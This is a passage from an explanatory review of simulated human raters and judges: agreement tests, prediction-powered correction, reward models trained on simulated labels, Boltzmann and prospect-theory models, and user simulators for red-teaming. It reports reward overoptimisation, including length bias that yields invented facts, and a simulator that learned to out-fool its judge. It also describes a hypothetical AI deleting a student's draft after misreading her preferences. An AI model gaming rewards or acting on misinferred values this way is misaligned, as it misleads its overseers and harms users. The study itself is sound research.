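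Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. It passed with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets. The 11 open models were all small, with roughly 3 to 14 billion weights, and most did much worse. The strongest models of late 2026 weren't included, so the totals could now be higher.

The task mattered more than the judge or the prompt. With the default prompt, every judge passed at predicting a restaurant review's star rating, but none passed at rating how persuasive a text is, how severe hate speech is, how well a caption fits a picture or how lonely a writer sounds. Subjectivity doesn't explain the failures. Raters agreed at only 0.31 on persuasiveness but at 0.90 on loneliness, and putting even the best judge on the loneliness panel cut agreement to 0.61. The use of a scale doesn't explain them either, since restaurant stars are also a scale. A developer evidently can't tell from a description of the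 task whether a judge will pass.

The dataset closest to reward modelling records how strongly people prefer one response to another. Human panels agreed at 0.28 on this dataset. With the default prompt, agreement in mixed panels ranged from 0.12 with a small Llama model to 0.33 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the labels got better or much worse depending on which model was the judge.

Passing the test means little when people hardly agree with each other. The margin grows as human disagreement grows. In simulations with human agreement below 0.05, a model that labelled at random passed in 62% to 92% of runs, but it never passed when agreement was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. In the datasets that asked for preferences between generated images, web pages, videos or voices, agreement was between 0.01 and 0.12.

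### Following the majority or imitating people

In the earlier task, every pair splits the raters 73 to 27, so two raters picked at random disagree on 39% of pairs. If each side wins equally often, chance would give 50%, so R_h is 0.21, barely above the recommended minimum. The table applies the formulas to four hypothetical stand-ins on a panel of three, with enough items that sampling error is negligible.

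| Stand-in | Disagrees with a random rater | Agreement of mixed panel | AltRA-Test | Equivalence variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the majority's answer | 27% | 0.38 | passes | fails |
| Picks each answer as often as people do | 39% | 0.21 | passes | passes |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0.07 | fails | fails |
| Always picks the minority's answer | 73% | −0.24 | fails | fails |

The model in the second row is a perfect cognitive model, and it passes only because of the margin. The model that always picks the majority's answer does much better, although no real rater is so consistent. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with separate categories, a judge that predicts the majority vote is also the best possible one under the older test. Rewarding majority prediction suits training on one label per item, but not simulating a panel of reviewers who sometimes approve bad code.

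Omar and colleagues offer the equivalence variant for studies of disagreement. A model also fails this variant if it raises agreement by more than the margin. The variant needs far more data, and with 300 items it passed only 52% of simulated models that were exactly as error-prone as people.

If every item resembled the seasons pair, a judge whose ratings reflect the correct date of the Earth's closest approach to the Sun would be in the last row. It would fail because its ratings were correct, while a judge that made the same mistake as the raters would pass.

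### Correcting simulated ratings with a few human ones

A stand-in that fails these tests can still save some human work if the developer needs only an average, such as the share of users who prefer a new chatbot's answers to the old one's. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose having the model rate a large set of items and people rate a small one. The model rates the small set too, which reveals its average error, and the developer subtracts that error from the result on the large set:

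estimate = mean of f over the N large-set items − mean of (f − Y) over the n small-set items

Suppose a model standing in for human raters prefers a new chatbot's answer in 68% of 10,000 pairs. People rate another 200 pairs, drawn at random from the same source. The stand-in prefers the new chatbot's answer in 66% of these, and people prefer it in 59%. The stand-in's figure is 7 points too high, so we subtract 7 points from 68% and estimate that people would prefer the new chatbot's answer in 61% of pairs.

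The 95% confidence interval around the estimate is

± 1.96 · √( var(f − Y)/n + var(f)/N )

With 10,000 simulated ratings, the second term almost vanishes, and the interval's width depends on how often the stand-in and the person disagree about the same pair. If they disagree on 20% of pairs, the interval is ±6.2 points, compared with ±6.8 for the 200 human ratings alone, so the simulated ratings add about as much precision as 40 more human ratings would. If they disagree on 10%, the interval narrows to ±4.4 points. At 30% it widens to ±7.6 points, and the developer would get a more precise estimate from the human ratings alone.

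A tuned version avoids that loss. It multiplies every model rating in the formula by a number λ, usually between 0 and 1, where 0 ignores the model and 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased, and that a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as the human ratings alone. The saving still depends on how informative the model's predictions are. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives how many human labels a study needs and finds that the number is the same with uninformative predictions as with no model.

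*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on simulated survey respondents and found that it did little to reduce the number of human answers needed. The three survey questions were about daily calorie intake, living standards compared with one's parents', and whether Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. Four ways of simulating the answers missed the true averages by 35% to 86%. Correcting them with 100 human answers and a tuned λ reduced the error to between 3% and 5%. But averaged over the questions, each method helped only as much as adding one to seven human respondents would have, and the best single result was equivalent to adding 14. Without tuning, using the simulated answers was equivalent to cutting the 100 human answers to between 57 and 68.

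These were small or cheap models, and a better predictor would save more. Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed number of human answers between fine-tuning the model and correcting its output. Using most of them for correction gave more accurate estimates, although fine-tuning on all of them is more common.

Developers already use such methods to compare AI systems. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends them to language model rankings in which earlier votes determine which two models people compare next. Most previous methods assumed that the choice of pairs didn't depend on the votes.

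Prediction-powered inference corrects the average but not the individual ratings. In the chatbot example, the developer can report 61% with a known uncertainty, but still doesn't know which of the 10,000 ratings are wrong. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to train a reward model on the ratings or rely on a single verdict. The human sample also has to come from the population the developer cares about.

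### Groups that disappear in the pool

A model can pass when tested against the whole pool of raters and still misrepresent some of them. Omar and colleagues simulated raters from a larger and a smaller group, each with its own correct answers. Models that labelled like the larger group usually passed, but those that faithfully labelled like the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool, even if they made fewer mistakes than the simulated raters.

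The remedy is to run the test within each group, using only that group's labels to form each panel. Omar and colleagues did this with a dataset in which the same 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. Four models passed on the whole pool, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 groups, which were defined by age, education, gender or race. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed among the 22 Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

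All these failures were narrow, and a model given 13 tests is more likely to fail at least one by chance, so the result is weak evidence that these three models misjudge Latinx raters in particular. It does show that passing the pooled test may not settle whether a model misjudges a particular group. The group-wise test also needs at least three labels per item from every group, which most rating projects don't collect, and someone has to decide which groups to include. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, treats the choice of whose perspectives to preserve as a normative question, which no test of agreement can answer.

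### Simulated raters who are too alike

A developer who needs ratings that reflect disagreement among people might run one model many times and treat each run as a separate rater. If the model picks answer A 73% of the time, a hundred runs will split about 73 to 27, like the real panel. But if the developer repeats the question, a different set of about 27 runs will pick answer B. Many of the 27 real raters who picked B would probably pick it again, because they know something about the Earth's orbit or dislike long answers.

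Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, measured this difference. In earlier research, people had twice picked the colour they associated with each of 199 words. Each person's two answers were more alike than answers from different people, which indicates that people hold different associations and aren't all guessing from a common one. On the paper's measure of this, people scored 15.8, and every simulated population scored well below that. Alignment training with human or AI feedback reduced the models' scores further, but only by about 0.5 on average.

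In another task, people judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. The estimated probability that people held more than one concept was 43% for an animal and 69% for a politician. Most of the simulated populations fell below these figures, and they generally showed no more variety about politicians than about animals. Alignment lowered the simulated figures by about eight points. Persona prompting did less to increase variety than adding unrelated or scrambled text to the prompt, so some of the variety developers can get from a model is noise. All ten models had 7 billion weights and are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

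Another way to estimate disagreement is to ask the model to predict how raters will split. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot answers. Asking the model directly what share of raters would say yes worked much better than running it ten times and counting its answers. On items where more than a third of raters dissented, asking directly did better in 98% of comparisons.

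Ni and colleagues also compared reasoning models with ordinary assistants built on the same base models. The reasoning models' forecasts were closer to the human split in 62% of comparisons on randomly chosen items, but in only 18% on the contested items. Ni and colleagues point out that reasoning models train on tasks with a single right answer, which prepares them poorly for questions on which people reasonably differ. Telling an ordinary assistant to think step by step, however, improved its forecasts. The reasoning models' poor results on contested items agree with Binz and colleagues' finding that post-training makes models worse at predicting people. This matters because a developer would naturally pick the most capable reasoner as a judge.

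### Predicting each rater separately

The most demanding approach is to predict what each rater will say, using models that researchers call perspectivist. Some of the methods come from film recommendation systems, which predict a customer's rating from those of customers with similar tastes. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) notes that these methods need extra components to process text, because a newly written answer, unlike a film, has no earlier ratings.

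Language models can read the answer, but according to the same paper's review of earlier studies, their success at imitating individual raters depends heavily on the task, and previous models didn't do particularly well. *Beyond Consensus* reports mixed results from attempts to improve this imitation through reasoning. It adds that most methods attribute disagreement to the raters' own biases, although the wording of the task can also cause it. If half of the raters take "better" to mean more accurate and half take it to mean more pleasant to read, a model of their personalities won't capture why they disagree, and a clearer guideline might resolve the disagreement.

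### Testing a behavioural foundation model

The replacement tests have so far covered judge models. Neither Calderon and colleagues nor Omar and colleagues included Centaur or a similar model, and no one seems to have published a test that does. The nearest case is one of Krsteski and colleagues' four methods, which fine-tuned language models on how 22 groups of Americans had answered 3,229 survey questions. Before correction, its average error was the largest of the four, mainly because it was far off on a free-text question about calorie intake, which was unlike its training data. On the two opinion questions, it did about as well as a model told only the respondents' demographics.

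Researchers have used Centaur in place of human participants and checked the results against human data. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), the AutoCog system revised psychological theories by testing them on Centaur's simulated choices. The revised theories predicted new human data better than the standard theories it started from. The paper warns that Centaur's errors could have led to theories that describe Centaur instead of people, and that AutoCog's own comparisons couldn't have detected this. It suggests using simulated data in early rounds and switching to people once the theories make similar predictions or the experiments move away from Centaur's training data. This role is more modest than that of a general participant simulator, for which Namazova and colleagues judged Centaur not yet reliable enough.

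AltRA-Test takes one label per item, but Centaur gives a probability for each option. A developer would therefore have to choose how to turn those probabilities into a label, a choice that doesn't arise with judge models. Using the most likely answer would measure how well Centaur predicts the majority, while drawing an answer at random from its probabilities would measure how well it imitates a rater. Omar and colleagues leave a version that compares whole distributions to future work. The developer would also have to decide what to put in the prompt, because Centaur predicts people best when the prompt includes their earlier choices. Testing it on isolated items would leave those choices out, and including them would require some of the human ratings that the stand-in was supposed to replace.

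## What happens when a reward model learns from simulated judgment?

Developers can use a model of human judgment in three ways when training an AI system. The model can produce the labels by choosing between answers as a rater would. It can help developers interpret labels from real people, whose choices don't always reflect what they want. It can also shape the loss that training minimises.

No one seems to have published a study of a reward model trained on ratings from Centaur or a similar model. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of simulated raters.

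### Annotators made from prompts

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built 13 simulated annotators for *AlpacaFarm* by giving different prompts to three OpenAI models. The annotators chose between two answers at a cost of $12 per 1,000 pairs, while crowdworkers cost $300. Their choices matched the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person's choices.

The team also wanted the simulated annotators to be as inconsistent as people. A single choice differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time for people, 26% for the simulated pool and 10% for a single GPT-4 prompt. For training, the team therefore flipped a quarter of the pool's labels at random, which raised its disagreement rate to 43%. Such flips would turn a 73 to 27 split into about 62 to 38 and shrink the reward gap from 1 to 0.47. The better-liked answer would still be chosen more often,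 but a reward model would need more labels to detect the difference.

Dubois and colleagues intended the simulator for comparing training methods before paying for human labels, and it worked well for that. Methods that ranked higher with simulated labels and judges also tended to rank higher with human ones (rank correlation 0.98). The simulator worked much less well for training a model for people to use. The table shows how often human judges preferred each trained model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

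| Source of the preference labels | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| None (instruction training only) | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators with flipped labels | 43% |

Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which more faithful simulators produce worse models. But human-like inconsistency can't fully explain the result, because real raters were also inconsistent and their labels produced the best model. The flipped labels were noisier than people's, and with only about 10,000 pairs, the reward model could average out little of the noise. The human labels also had an advantage because the judges came from the same pool of crowdworkers as the raters and probably shared their tastes.

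A behavioural foundation model would avoid some of the noise, because a developer could fit the reward model directly to the predicted 73% preference for answer A in the seasons example instead of sampling individual choices. The reward model would then need fewer labels to learn what raters prefer, but it would still learn to prefer the answer with the error.

### How a taste for length becomes a reward

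People in the AlpacaFarm study preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and the simulated annotators did so 64% of the time. Suppose that two answers are equally good and that raters still pick the longer one 62% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between their rewards is

ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent raters' preference for length separately from quality. It scores the longer answer 0.49 higher, just as it would if the answer were better. That is about half of answer A's lead over answer B in the seasons example. A longer answer could contain an error that lowers its score by 0.4 and still score higher than the shorter one.

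Optimisation can greatly increase the effect of this bonus. The RLHF formula given earlier multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), so the bonus multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by 1.6 when β is 1 and by 134 when β is 0.1. The simulated annotators' 64% corresponds to a bonus of 0.58, which multiplies the odds by 315 when β is 0.1. A two-point difference between people and their simulation can therefore have a large effect on the trained model.

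The bonus for length alone may be smaller, because the 62% comes from ordinary pairs of answers, and some of the longer ones were probably better. But training did make answers longer, from an average of 278 characters before preference training to 683 after 40 steps of reinforcement learning with human labels, and 638 after 20 steps with simulated labels.

Some of the added text was false. When asked who made Berlin, the original model replied in one sentence that the German people had. The model trained on human labels gave a detailed history in which Otto von Bismarck was the city's mayor. The model trained on simulated labels wrote that Celtic tribes founded Berlin and that the Romans renamed it "Berlinium".

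### A simulator fitted to human choices

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator closer to a cognitive model. The simulator is a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and fitted to real human feedback. It scores two answers, converts the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and uses that probability to draw a choice at random. Its choices therefore vary without the need to flip some of them at random afterward.

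The team used these choices to train a language model with 9 billion weights. For each prompt, the model generated 16 answers, and an ensemble of 100 small networks predicted which answer in each pair the simulator would choose. The simulator then chose between the two answers for which the networks' predictions differed most, since that choice would be the most informative. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched conventional training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project that a million choices would be as effective as a billion under the conventional method.

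The same simulator also judged the trained models' answers. If it favors longer answers more than people do, a trained model could raise its win rate by writing more. Because both methods were judged by the same simulator, comparing their win rates is fairer than relying on either one alone, but a method that learns preferences faster may also learn the simulator's quirks faster.

The simulator's choices also follow exactly the Bradley-Terry formula used to train the reward model, whereas real raters' choices may not. Asghari and colleagues point out that their simulator is much larger than the models they train, so its choices are more complex than those models can easily copy. This makes the test harder but doesn't show that the choices resemble people's. The tenfold saving has been shown only with simulated feedback, so the experiment still needs to be repeated with real raters.

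### The Boltzmann model

Developers who collect real labels also need a model of people, because they have to infer what the raters value from what they chose. The usual assumption is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of a choice depends on its value:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β · value)

Here β measures how rational the person is and is unrelated to the β in the RLHF formula. When β is 0, the person chooses at random. As β grows, the person picks the best option more reliably. With two options and β at 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the person picks an answer worth 1 more than the other 73% of the time. With β at 0.5, the person picks it 62% of the time.

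A 62 to 38 split could come from careful raters who see little difference between the answers, or from careless raters who would see a large difference if they looked. From the choices alone, a developer can estimate only the difference in value multiplied by β, which measures how strongly a rater's choices depend on that difference. This hardly matters if every rater has the same β, because doubling all the rewards leaves their order unchanged. It matters more when a developer pools careful and careless groups who rated different items.

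Yu and colleagues describe the same assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations instead of ratings. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and one common way to choose among them is to assume that the probability of a whole course of action grows exponentially with the reward it earns.

Researchers also use the Boltzmann model to simulate raters whose reliability they can control. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that breaks long answers into separate claims and links similar ones. Simulations suggested that this would improve accuracy, mainly for people who were unsure. A study with 160 real participants then found an improvement of 4.7%, rising to 6.4% among those who were unsure, although each comparison took 18 seconds longer. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the preferences in an existing dataset of human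 feedback, so the study can't show whether the raters noticed more factual errors.

The simulation worked here because the team wanted to know what happens when people are unsure, and random mistakes represent that reasonably well. Systematic mistakes are a bigger problem because, for any β above zero, the Boltzmann model implies that people value the more popular answer more. For the seasons pair, it implies that raters value answer A more, even if they care about accuracy but don't know when the Earth is closest to the Sun.

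*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. An observer who assumes only random mistakes can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias could be worse. If the observer assumes that the student overvalues immediate pleasure, it might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and an AI system acting on this might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

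A bias can also make behaviour more informative if the observer knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which one is larger.

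### Why choices can't separate values from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that even a perfect cognitive model wouldn't be enough to infer a person's preferences. They imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation, which is what a flawless version of Centaur would provide. The observer tries to divide this behaviour into a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which represents how the person gets from wants to actions, biases included.

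Any reward can fit the person's behaviour, because some planner turns that reward into the actions the person takes. The planner could, for example, ignore the reward and always produce those actions. Further observation can't rule this out, because the observer already knows everything the person would do.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and show that choosing the simplest favours absurd explanations. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do at every moment. A third is that the person is perfectly irrational and always does the opposite of what they want.

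Each of these explanations needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter, because every explanation must reproduce the behaviour. A realistic account would be longer, since it also has to specify the person's biases. For example, it might have to include that irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the observer found the realistic account, reversing both the reward and the planner would fit the behaviour equally well and be barely longer. In the reversed version, the person wants the opposite of what we think they want and is correspondingly bad at getting it.

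The argument about simplicity is incomplete, because what counts as simple depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer only qualitative arguments that the realistic account must be longer. But the result that any reward can fit the behaviour does not depend on either point.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to bring "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. In the seasons example, a perfect cognitive model would predict that most raters prefer answer A and that many would switch to B after reading a fact-check. Every choice fits both the view that the fact-check revealed what the raters wanted all along, which seems the more natural reading, and the view that it changed what they wanted. People routinely agree about each other's mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people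 share many of these assumptions.

The preference for longer answers raises the same problem. Subtracting 0.49 from the longer answer's score would treat the whole preference as bias, but some people do want more detail. The 62% alone doesn't show how much of the bonus to remove.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether modest assumptions are enough to learn a person's biases and values together. They simulated people moving around small grids with walls, rewards and penalties. Some were rational, while others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and each type also had a version that made random mistakes. The researchers trained a neural network to model how these people planned, then used a program to infer the rewards from their routes.

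The team tried two assumptions. In one version, it first trained the network on 7,000 examples with known rewards. In the other, it first trained the network to imitate a rational planner, then adjusted it from there. The table shows the average reward that acting on the inferred rewards could earn, as a share of the maximum.

| How the network modelled the person | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
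| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| Learned, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learned from examples with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned with neither assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. A wrong assumption could be disastrous. When the network assumed perfect rationality but the person was Boltzmann-rational, the share fell to 8.5%. Without either helpful assumption, learning failed almost completely, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument suggests.

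The network that failed was the best at predicting behaviour. For the rational person, it correctly predicted 72.4% of moves on new grids, but the rewards it inferred were worth 2.6% of the maximum. A method that used an exact planning algorithm instead of a neural network predicted 25.7% of the moves, partly because several moves are often equally good, yet the rewards it inferred were worth 98.1% of the maximum. A developer who chose between these methods by their predictions would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted. This is a strong reason not to choose a stand-in for reward modelling by its negative log-likelihood alone.

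Shah and colleagues were not optimistic about their approach. For the rational person, the learned planners reached only about 87%, so replacing exact planning with a neural network lost roughly as much performance as learning the biases had gained elsewhere. They recommend combining data with biases that psychologists already understand. Their experiments used simulated people on small grids, and neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, so the measured loss is probably out of date. Even with better networks, the approach still needs an assumption about values.

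### Prospect theory in the loss

A developer can also build a theory of human judgment into the loss function. One such theory is prospect theory, an account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Under this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. Each further gain or loss matters less to them than the one before, and a loss affects them more than a gain of the same size.

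*KTO* (2024), short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, applies this idea to language models. It needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer, such as a thumbs up or down, instead of a comparison between two answers. The loss, which *SLIME* (2026) sets out in full, is

desirable answer: λ_D · (1 − σ(k(r − z)))

undesirable answer: λ_U · σ(k(r − z))

Here r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began, and the reference point z measures how far the whole model has moved from its starting point. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) also appears in the Bradley-Terry formula. The constant k sets how quickly the curve flattens, and the two λs are the weights for desirable and undesirable answers.

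With k at 0.1 and both weights at 1, a desirable answer at the reference point has a loss of 0.50. The loss falls to 0.27 when r − z is 10, 0.12 when it is 20, and 0.05 when it is 30. Each step reduces the loss by less, just as each further gain adds less value in prospect theory. If the model raises r through a crude change that affects all its answers, z rises too and the loss barely improves.

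*SLIME* says KTO matches or exceeds direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) extends KTO to image generators and describes it as resilient to noisy preference data.

This success is weak evidence that raters follow prospect theory. KTO's designers replaced the original theory's curve with σ because that curve made training unstable, and developers choose the weights instead of measuring how strongly raters dislike losses. *Step-KTO* (2025) uses the same loss for mathematics without human judgment, since a program labels an answer desirable if it matches the reference solution. KTO also doesn't correct mistaken labels.

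### Overoptimisation against a simulated human

A reward model only approximates the judgments it learned from, so training hard against it tends to exploit its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion weights. They used its labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the score from the large one, which they called the gold reward.

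One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one with the highest score. The gold reward then followed the curve

R = d(a − b·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant a sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how soon it falls.

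If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1.0 when the model writes about 150 answers per prompt. It falls to 0.66 at 60,000 answers, even though the small reward model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it still fit at up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with b · ln d in place of b · d.

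Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike any in the small reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random errors in the small reward model can't explain the fall. If those errors vary as much as true quality does, about half of any gain in the score is real, so the gold reward should grow more slowly but keep growing.

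Larger reward models and more data both improved the gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

AlpacaFarm later showed the same rise and fall with real people as both raters and judges. Labels from the single GPT-4 prompt produced no fall, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer. Randomly flipping 25% of the labels restored the fall, but the match with people was partly by design, because the team chose 25% as the lowest rate they tried that produced overoptimisation.

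Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge and reports that methods such as DPO follow the same curve as reinforcement learning. A correction for length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### How much cheap labels help

Simulated labels are cheap enough that a developer could simply collect far more of them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much this helps, with a reward model of 70 billion weights in place of the human. They prove that the achievable gain is at most

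σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is now the standard deviation of the rewards, K is the limit on the divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of the compared answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning resembles picking the highest of many random draws from a bell curve. The best of 100 draws is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above it.

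In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the peak gold reward grew roughly with the square root of ln M as the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but steeper curves fitted much worse. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels. The researchers leave a test with human preferences to future work.

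At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, $13,000 buys about 10,000 human examples or 1.3 million synthetic ones. If the gain is proportional to the square root of ln M, where M is the number of examples, the larger dataset raises the peak by only about 24%, even if every synthetic label is as good as a human one. A consistent bias in the synthetic labels could easily cancel that advantage.

The proof by Aouad and colleagues is consistent with the large savings Asghari and colleagues report. The proof assumes that the developer picks the pairs without knowing anything about their rewards, whereas Asghari and colleagues' algorithm uses what it has already learned to pick the next pair. Cheap labels may therefore be most useful when the developer can request them during training.

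Fresh labels also reduce overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b · d · ln k to the final gold reward. Simulated raters make such rounds affordable. But if the same simulator labels every round, the new labels bring the reward model closer to the simulator without correcting the simulator where it differs from people.

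Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the labels people give can also differ from what those people want, a gap their experiment couldn't measure. If the simulated human misses the same plausible-looking errors as real raters, the gold reward can keep rising while the answers become less accurate.

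## Can simulated people replace real ones in red-teaming?

Some of the harm a chatbot can do appears only over the course of a conversation. Suppose a man writes that his neighbours are tapping his phone. The chatbot might agree more warmly at each turn and leave him more certain than before. To catch this before it harms a real person, a developer can use a user simulator, a model that plays the human side of a conversation. The developer gives it a description of the man and what he wants. The simulator and the chatbot then exchange messages for perhaps twenty turns, and a judge model, a fixed rule or a person checks the transcript for harm.

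The simulator can also play an ordinary customer who has lost her order number, a confused patient, or a hostile user who keeps rewording a refused request. Researchers can test persuasion this way without hurting anyone. The system under test tries to change the simulated person's mind or get money out of her, and its score depends on how far it succeeds.

A simulated user has to write, react to what it is told and decide when to give up. This is harder than the task of the simulated annotators in the previous section, which only had to choose between two answers.

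### Training a model to write like a user

Most developers simulate users by telling an assistant to act as one, although Binz and colleagues found that post-training makes models less human-like. In *AutoSim* (2026), a paper on conversational search, the default simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, while real searchers wrote 12.8. Better prompts changed such averages, but a classifier could still tell simulated sessions from real ones, and only retraining the simulator closed that gap.

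One way to retrain a simulator is to reward it for reproducing what a real user wrote next. But the same person could have written many different things at that point. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, therefore reward replies that a judge model can't tell from the user's own. The judge sees the user's history, the real reply and the simulated one, and gives a score s from 1 (the real reply looks more like the user's) to 7 (the simulated one does). The reward is

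r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 4, the midpoint, earns 0.5, while 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. The cap is there because, in early trials, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real person's.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small assistant, Qwen3-8B, on real replies from chatbot conversations and Reddit threads. Each reply came with a line of reasoning about why the user might have written it. They then trained this simulator with reinforcement learning. It wrote four replies at each point, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely.

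The team compared this method with three others. The first stopped after the fine-tuning, and the second rewarded replies for covering the same content as the real one. The third rewarded the simulator for giving the real reply a high probability, which is close to how Binz and colleagues trained Centaur. This third method did worst of the reward methods with an AI judge, so the team left it out of the test with people.

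In that test, 360 people saw a user's history and two replies, and picked the one they thought the user had written. The table shows how often they picked the simulator's reply. Each figure is based on 600 choices.

| Training | Chatbot conversations | Reddit threads |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Reward for fooling the judge | 57% | 50% |

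On chatbot conversations, the new reward did significantly better than both alternatives. But its score was 57%, and a perfect imitation would score 50%, so people found the simulated reply convincing more often than the real one. That could happen if the simulator writes what a typical user would say, while real users are sometimes odd. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the real user abruptly changed the subject, and every model they tried continued with the old one.

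The human judges were also not very good at the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the real reply at least as accurately as they did in most conditions, so a score near 50% partly reflects the judges' limits. Each choice also concerned a single reply after a real conversation, so the test doesn't cover red-teaming runs, where the simulator's own earlier messages accumulate. Wang and colleagues also warn that a model trained to pass for a particular person would suit impersonation and fraud.

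### The same test with people and with simulators

τ-bench is a set of customer service tasks in which an AI agent changes flight bookings or handles returns, normally with a language model as the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the customer's part to 451 people on 165 tasks, then to 31 simulators, and kept the agent the same.

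The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. Its failure rate was therefore 36.4% with people but 22.2% with the simulators where it did best, so testing with those simulators understated the failure rate by about two-fifths.

This may be because the simulators were easier for the agent to deal with than real customers, which Zhou and colleagues call "easy mode". In the transcripts, GPT-4o wrote short messages in 1% of its turns, compared with 29% for people, and was polite in 49%, compared with 15% for people. Simulators tended to give their name, email address and order number right away, whereas a customer might say only that she needs help with a return. The simulators rarely responded angrily when something went wrong.

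More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Four models fine-tuned to act like users or characters gave success rates below the human figure, but Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the models' trouble following the task. One of them sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

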